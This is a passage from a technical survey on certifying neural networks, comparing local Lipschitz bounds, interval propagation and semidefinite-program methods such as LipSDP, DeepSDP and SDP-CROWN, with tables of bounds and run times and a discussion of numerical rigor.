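For a second classifier, trained for robustness, the local bounds gave a mean certified radius of 0.0122, 6.14 times the radius from the product of weight norms. Most of this gain did not come from local information, since at radius 1/2 the bound was the same for all 20 images and already 3.94 times smaller than the product. Using smaller regions gave the remaining factor of about 1.56.

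Both classifiers use ELU, which equals v for positive v and γ(eᵛ − 1) for negative v. The paper's formula gives slope γ on every negative interval, but the true slope is γeᵛ. The ELU results are valid only if the program used the general rule instead of this formula. The ReLU results suggest that the program used the general rule, because the printed ReLU formula assigns [0, 1] to every neuron and could not have produced the gains below.

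### Local against global programs

Xu and Sivaranjani also compared methods on 20 random ReLU networks, using a ball of radius 1 for the local method. Both global methods in the table use the slope range [0, 1]. LipSDP chooses all multipliers jointly, with one per neuron, while ECLipsE, Xu and Sivaranjani's 2024 method, chooses them layer by layer.

| Layers × neurons | LipSDP, global | ECLipsE, global | ECLipsE-Gen-Local |
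|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 40 | 3.77 (7.4 s) | 4.94 (4.8 s) | 4.57 (7.3 s) |
| 20 × 40 | 3.19 (51 s) | 10.6 (23 s) | 0.170 (32 s) |
| 20 × 60 | 1.62 (211 s) | 4.85 (37 s) | 3.83 (55 s) |
| 25 × 20 | 4.50 (9.0 s) | 22.4 (21 s) | 24.6 (34 s) |
| 25 × 60 | 7.95 (417 s) | 34.2 (44 s) | 0.002 (36 s) |

The paper describes the local bounds as equal to or better than LipSDP's, but they were looser on 11 of the 20 networks. Choosing the multipliers layer by layer can loosen the bound more than the local slopes tighten it. ECLipsE is a fairer comparison because it also chooses them layer by layer, and the local bound was tighter than ECLipsE's on 17 of the 20 networks. Solving for all the multipliers together, using the local slopes, would remove this disadvantage because the resulting bound cannot be looser than LipSDP's.

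The results were just as uneven on larger ELU networks. For 40 layers of 100 neurons, the local bound was 0.00005 and took 661 seconds to compute, while LipSDP, applied to ten-layer pieces, gave a bound of 443 in 625 seconds. For 60 layers of the same width, the local bound was 6,496 and LipSDP's was 5,743.

### An earlier approach: bounding the Jacobian

Over a ball, a network's Lipschitz constant is at most the largest norm of its Jacobian, because the segment between any two points in the ball stays in the ball. For two hidden layers, the Jacobian is W³D₂W²D₁W¹, where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices of activation slopes. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) bounds this product by linear propagation.

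The difficult terms are products pd, where d is the slope of an unstable ReLU neuron and p is an entry of the factors to its left. If p lies in [a, b] with a < 0 < b and d in [0, 1], then

a(b − p)/(b − a) ≤ pd ≤ b(p − a)/(b − a).

These are the tightest linear bounds on the product. The older method RecurJac instead used the constants a and b, which do not depend on p.

The experiments measure inputs and outputs by their largest entry, so the values cannot be compared with those above. The next table is for a three-layer network with 16 inputs and 64 neurons per hidden layer. The product of its weight norms is 33.02 at every radius.

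| Radius | Exact value | Linear propagation | With branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.49 (7.8 s) | 15.49 (4.3 s) | 15.49 (5.5 s) |
| 0.05 | 15.71 (404 s) | 16.00 (5.4 s) | 15.82 (14 s) |
| 0.1 | not found in 1,000 s | 17.45 (6.4 s) | 16.30 (14 s) |
| 0.2 | not found in 1,000 s | 40.34 (5.8 s) | 32.70 (60 s) |

At radius 0.2, linear propagation gives a looser local bound than the product of weight norms, which uses no local information. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) likewise describes bound propagation as uninformative on large domains, but notes that local constants can be computed to any accuracy in polynomial time when the radius is small enough.

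Linear propagation also handled image classifiers that were too large for LipSDP. For a six-layer convolutional network on TinyImageNet, the product of weight norms gave an average bound of 87 million. Shi and colleagues reduced this to about 25,000 in 137 seconds.

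## What the combined analysis costs

Solving the semidefinite programs takes nearly all the time in a combined analysis, and interval propagation takes a negligible share. Local bounds therefore save time mainly by making those programs smaller.

### Counting the operations

Interval propagation multiplies once by W and once by |W| in each layer, so it takes about as much computation as running the network twice. An ACAS Xu network, with 5 inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and 5 outputs, has 13,000 weights, so computing its intervals takes about 26,000 scalar multiplications.

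The semidefinite program for the same network has a matrix with 306 rows, one for each input, each hidden neuron and the constant. An interior-point solver, the standard kind for these programs, typically takes a few dozen steps. At each step it factors matrices of this size, and the work grows with the cube of the number of rows. Since 306³ is about 29 million, one factorization takes roughly a thousand times as much work as computing the intervals.

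At each step, the solver must also solve a linear system with one equation per multiplier. If this system is dense, the work grows with the cube of the number of multipliers. Three multipliers per neuron, one per input and the bound d make 906 unknowns. Including a multiplier for every pair of neurons adds 44,850 more.

Suppose that the intervals fix the signs of 60 per cent of the neurons and the analyst removes them. The table shows the effect.

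| | 300 neurons | 120 neurons | Reduction in cubic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows of the matrix | 306 | 126 | 14 times |
| Unknowns without pairs | 906 | 366 | 15 times |
| Unknowns with all pairs | 45,756 | 7,506 | 227 times |

These figures are calculated, not measured, and the 60 per cent is an assumption. By these figures, removing neurons helps most when the program couples all pairs of neurons. In double precision, the dense linear system for all pairs would take about 17 gigabytes of memory with 300 neurons and 0.5 gigabytes with 120.

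Some multipliers add computation without improving the bound. A box with n inputs satisfies 2n² − n quadratic inequalities formed from products of its limits, or 45 for five inputs. Fazlyab and colleagues found that the n inequalities that each involve only one input gave bounds as tight as those from the full set.

The total time also depends on the number of programs to solve. Bounding five outputs from above and below takes ten programs, and searching over interval sizes in a feedback loop takes one program for each size.

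### The DeepSDP measurements

Fazlyab and colleagues measured the bounds and computation times of their program, DeepSDP, on random ReLU networks with ten inputs and one output. Each input could vary by 0.2 in either direction. They compared DeepSDP with an exact mixed-integer solver, an older semidefinite relaxation and a linear-programming relaxation. The table gives averages over 100 networks for each depth.

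| Hidden layers | Exact maximum | DeepSDP | Older semidefinite relaxation | Linear programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 (0.04 s) | 1.12 (0.82 s) | 1.13 (0.55 s) | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 (26.0 s) | 2.52 (8.3 s) | 2.74 (4.7 s) | 7.62 |
| 3 | – | 11.08 (34 s) | 12.21 (31 s) | 50.60 |
| 4 | – | 47.74 (79 s) | 54.15 (95 s) | 368.65 |
| 5 | – | 218.8 (165 s) | 266.3 (208 s) | 3004.9 |

Fazlyab and colleagues describe the linear program's running times as negligible, but with five layers its bound was almost 14 times as large as DeepSDP's. The older semidefinite relaxation gave a bound 1 per cent looser than DeepSDP's with one layer and 22 per cent looser with five. It ran faster than DeepSDP on the shallower networks and slower on the deeper ones.

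DeepSDP's running time grew about 200-fold from one layer to five. If all layers had the same width, the number of neurons grew fivefold, so the running time grew slightly faster than the cube of the number of neurons.

The table does not show how much local bounds contributed, because Fazlyab and colleagues ran interval propagation before every experiment. It also compares against methods from 2019, before α-CROWN. Azuma and colleagues wrote in 2025 that DeepSDP is less accurate than other verification methods because its relaxation is not always exact.

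### Splitting the matrix by layers

Most entries of the large matrix are zero when each activation constraint involves only one neuron. Such a constraint contains the neuron's output and its pre-activation, which depends only on the previous layer. The nonzero entries therefore lie in overlapping blocks, each covering two adjacent layers and the constant.

A solver can test these blocks separately. The quadratic form

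−a² + 2ab − 2b² + 2bc − c² = −(a − b)² − (b − c)²

shows how. It has no term in ac, so it splits into one part in a and b and another in b and c. Each part is nonpositive, which proves that the whole form is nonpositive. The parts share the coefficient of b², and the solver has to decide how to divide it between them.

A theorem guarantees that such a split exists whenever the pattern of nonzero entries is chordal. The pattern can be drawn as a graph with a point for each row and a line between two points if their shared entry may be nonzero. It is chordal if every loop of four or more points has a line between two points that are not neighbours on the loop. A matrix with this pattern is negative semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of negative semidefinite matrices, one for each group of mutually connected points that cannot be enlarged, so the split loses no accuracy.

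For an upper bound on one ACAS Xu output, the 306 rows split into one block of 56 and five of 101. The sum of the cubes of the block sizes is about 5.4 times smaller than 306³. The speedup may be smaller than this because adjacent blocks share 51 rows, and dividing the shared entries between blocks adds 1,326 unknowns for each of the five overlaps.

Some claims also connect the input to the last hidden layer, for example that the output vector is at most κ times as long as the input vector. Xue and colleagues handle any such quadratic claim by adding the last hidden layer to every block. For ACAS Xu, the largest block then has 151 rows. They split the blocks again by zeroing the entries that link the last hidden layer to the other layers in a block. As printed, this rule also zeroes the entries that link the last two hidden layers. The program needs those entries, so the final block requires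 a different split.

Xue and colleagues tested the method on networks that predict the motion of a pole balanced on a cart. To predict several time steps, they chained copies of a network with four hidden layers of 40 neurons each. With three steps, the matrix had about 484 rows, and DeepSDP sometimes ran out of memory on a computer with 692 gigabytes. They plot the faster methods' run times for up to 30 steps, or 120 hidden layers and 4,800 neurons. The version with two rounds of splitting scaled best.

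Part of DeepSDP's difficulty came from how the software stated the problem. When Xue and colleagues gave the solver the equivalent dual problem, DeepSDP often ran more than ten times faster. It was then faster than the version with one round of splitting in nearly all the larger tests, and faster than the version with two rounds on shallow networks. This surprised them, and they suspected that the solver's heuristics were responsible. Another likely reason is that the original form needs an equation for each of the matrix's roughly 117,000 distinct entries, while the dual needs only about one per multiplier.

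Fazlyab and colleagues avoid chaining networks over several time steps by enclosing the states after each step in a polytope, which they use as the input set for the next. The programs stay small, but each new step loses any dependence between states that the polytope does not capture.

Local bounds fit well with the split because a constraint on a single neuron's range adds no links between layers. They can also be necessary to get any bound on the network's output. When Xue and colleagues bounded the ratio of output length to input length for the cart networks, the sector constraints alone gave no bound. Constraints from the neuron intervals alone gave bounds between 2.5 and 2.8 for one to five steps, and adding the sector constraints tightened them.

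Splitting by layers does not help with wide layers, since each block must contain at least two complete layers, but removing inactive neurons makes the layers narrower. If intervals showed that 30 of the 50 neurons in every ACAS Xu layer were inactive, the 101-row blocks would shrink to 41 rows. Splitting and removal together would lower the sum of cubes by a factor of about 79. Substituting for active neurons is less helpful because it links layers that were not adjacent.

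### Dropping couplings between neurons

Leaving out all pair constraints removes the most multipliers, but loses the tighter bounds these constraints give in deep networks. Pair constraints within a layer would preserve the block pattern, because both neurons depend on the same previous layer. But the useful pair constraints connect neurons in different layers, which fills in the zero entries that make the split possible.

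Removing only the couplings within layers eliminates just 7,350 of the 44,850 pairs in an ACAS Xu network, leaving 37,500. Intervals that fix 60 per cent of the signs reduce the 44,850 pairs to 7,140. Thirty blocks of ten neurons, the largest block size that Khalife and colleagues used on these networks, contain only 1,350 pairs.

Newton and Papachristodoulou omit pair constraints and instead allow the multipliers to be polynomials, which can also tighten the bounds. Polynomial multipliers make the matrix much larger unless the method exploits sparsity. For an ACAS Xu network, a dense certificate with all terms up to degree four would need a matrix with 46,971 rows, compared with 306 for a quadratic certificate.

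### Splitting the input set

Dividing the input set into smaller boxes narrows the intervals and fixes the signs of more neurons, but the analyst must then prove the claim on every box. Halving the range of each of n inputs gives 2ⁿ boxes, which is 32 for ACAS Xu's five inputs but far too many for images with hundreds of pixels. For an image, the analyst can halve only the few ranges that matter most.

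The smaller programs can offset part of the extra work. If the intervals fix no signs on the full ACAS Xu input set but 60 per cent on each of the 32 boxes, a cubic-time step would take 32 × 126³ operations across all the boxes, about 2.2 times as many as for the original program. Splitting would reduce the work only if the intervals fixed at least 70 per cent of the signs on each box. The analyst can solve the 32 programs in parallel, and may accept more work for a tighter bound.

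Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, replaces the semidefinite program on each box with an eigenvalue check. The aim is to prove that a feedback loop is contracting, which means that the distance between any two trajectories shrinks under a suitable measure of distance. This requires a symmetric matrix A(x) to be negative semidefinite at every state x in a region. The method works as follows:

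1. Propagate intervals through the networks that define the controller and the distance.
2. Use the intervals to bound the activation slopes, and then every entry of A(x).
3. Build one matrix G from the upper bounds of the diagonal entries and the largest possible magnitudes of the others.
4. If no eigenvalue of G is positive, the condition holds on the whole box. Otherwise, halve the box in every dimension and repeat.

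For an inverted pendulum with two states, Davydov started with 16² = 256 boxes and used the eigenvalues of the boxes' matrices as the training loss. After 20,000 rounds of training, the condition held for all angles within 160 degrees of upright and all speeds up to 5.33 radians per second. The controller could apply up to four times the maximum gravitational torque. The check does not prove that trajectories stay in this region, so a guarantee of convergence would still need a containment condition like the one for ellipsoids.

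Splitting cannot remove all the conservatism, because G ignores the signs of the off-diagonal entries. For example, a 3 × 3 matrix with −1 on the diagonal and −0.6 elsewhere has only negative eigenvalues, but changing −0.6 to 0.6 gives an eigenvalue of 0.2, so the check would fail on even the smallest box. Larger systems may have this problem, but the pendulum example does not, because it has only two states and the sign of the single off-diagonal entry does not affect the eigenvalues.

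### Using a semidefinite argument to improve linear propagation

The methods above use intervals, which are quick to compute, to support a semidefinite program. *SDP-CROWN* instead uses a semidefinite relaxation, solved by hand in advance, to improve the lines in linear propagation.

The improvement is easiest to see for n ReLU neurons whose pre-activations lie in a ball of radius ρ around zero. Since ReLU(v) = (v + |v|)/2, the sum of their outputs is

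Σ ReLU(vᵢ) = ½Σvᵢ + ½Σ|vᵢ|.

If we know only that each vᵢ lies in [−ρ, ρ], the last term can be as large as nρ/2. In the ball, Σ|vᵢ| is at most √n times the length of v, so the last term is at most √n ρ/2. This makes the constant in the linear bound √n times smaller, which is 100 times smaller for 10,000 neurons.

The general formula covers any weighted sum of ReLU outputs and a ball with any centre. It adds one adjustable parameter per layer, while a full semidefinite program needs about n² parameters for a layer of n neurons. α-CROWN can tune the new parameter together with its lower slopes.

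The improvement is at most a factor of √n. One passage in the paper calls √n the smallest improvement, but the two constants can be equal, for example if only one neuron has a negative weight. The proof covers only one ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero, and the evidence for deeper networks and other centres is experimental.

The next table gives the share of 200 images that each method certified under Euclidean perturbations. Times are per image, except those for the product of weight norms, which are totals. The second column gives the upper limit on the share any method could certify, as established by attacks. ConvLarge for CIFAR-10 has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters.

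| Network | Limit | SDP-CROWN | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | Product of weight norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, MLP | 54% | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 36% (302 s) | 29% (0.02 s) |
| Digits, ConvLarge | 84% | 79.5% (88 s) | 0% (66 s) | 0% (307 s) | 77% (1 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 55.5% | 49% (12 s) | 7.5% (3.8 s) | 20% (201 s) | 39% (0.2 s) |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 72.5% | 63.5% (73 s) | 2.5% (47 s) | 5% (289 s) | 47.5% (1.2 s) |

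SDP-CROWN certified far more images than α-CROWN in every row and took at most about three times as long. The training kept the networks' weight norms small, which also helps the simple Lipschitz bound in the last column. On the large digit classifier, that bound came within 2.5 percentage points of SDP-CROWN.

A full semidefinite program was practical only for the MLP, the smallest network. It certified 53 per cent of the images, almost the limit, but took 0.3 hours per image. SDP-CROWN was over 400 times faster and certified 32.5 per cent. The paper describes SDP-CROWN's tightness as approaching that of semidefinite methods, but the gap here is large.

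On the MLP, a linear program with the same pre-activation intervals as the full semidefinite program certified only 9 per cent, so good intervals were not enough for this network without the semidefinite relaxation.

SDP-CROWN also covers fewer problems than quadratic-constraint programs. Its formula gives linear bounds for ReLU networks whose inputs lie in a ball or an ellipsoid. Quadratic-constraint programs also handle tanh activations, quadratic claims that relate inputs to outputs, and the stability of feedback loops.

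### When a numerical result is a proof

A rigorous certificate has to account for rounding errors and for the solver's tolerance.

The program should round the lower end of each interval and the lower sector slope α down, and the upper end and upper slope β up. The deployed network also introduces rounding errors. In single precision, the error in a sum of 50 products is at most about three millionths of the sum of their magnitudes, whatever the order of addition. Widening the intervals by this margin at each layer keeps them valid for the deployed network. The matrix inequality still describes the network in exact arithmetic, so the analyst must also add a bound on the accumulated rounding error to the certified output bound.

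The solver may return slightly negative values for multipliers that must be nonnegative. The analyst should set these to zero, rebuild the matrix M = M_in + M_mid + M_out, and check that it still satisfies the matrix inequality. If the solver split the matrix into blocks, the check should use the whole matrix, because the blocks may add up to it only approximately.

The largest eigenvalue of M may still be a small positive number instead of zero. Let τ > 0 be an upper bound on it. For the claim cᵀf(x) ≤ d, every run of the network then satisfies

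2(cᵀf(x) − d) ≤ ξᵀMξ ≤ τ‖ξ‖².

Without a limit on ξ, this proves nothing. But the intervals limit every entry of ξ, so they give a number B with ‖ξ‖² ≤ B. The certified bound is therefore

cᵀf(x) ≤ d + τB/2.

With τ = 10⁻⁸ and 305 inputs and neuron outputs, each of magnitude at most 10, the correction is about 0.00015. If the magnitudes can reach 1,000, the correction grows to about 1.5, which may be too large to ignore. Tighter intervals also reduce this correction.

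The bound τ also needs a proof, for example by factoring τI − M while tracking the rounding errors to show that the matrix is positive semidefinite. This extra factorization takes far less work than solving the program. The correction matters more for some solvers designed for large sparse programs. Newton and Papachristodoulou note that one of them, CDCS, scales better but often gives less accurate solutions.

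A stability proof for a feedback loop cannot absorb the error in this way, because the energy-like function must decrease even very close to the equilibrium. The analyst can instead require the matrix in the decrease condition to be at most −εI, with ε well above the solver's tolerance, and then check that the computed matrix is negative definite. If the ellipsoid extends slightly beyond the assumed intervals, the analyst can shrink it by multiplying P and all the multipliers by the same number just above 1, and the decrease condition still holds.

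SDP-CROWN avoids the problem of solver tolerance and leaves only rounding errors, because its formula, like α-CROWN's lines, gives a valid bound for every allowed value of its parameters.
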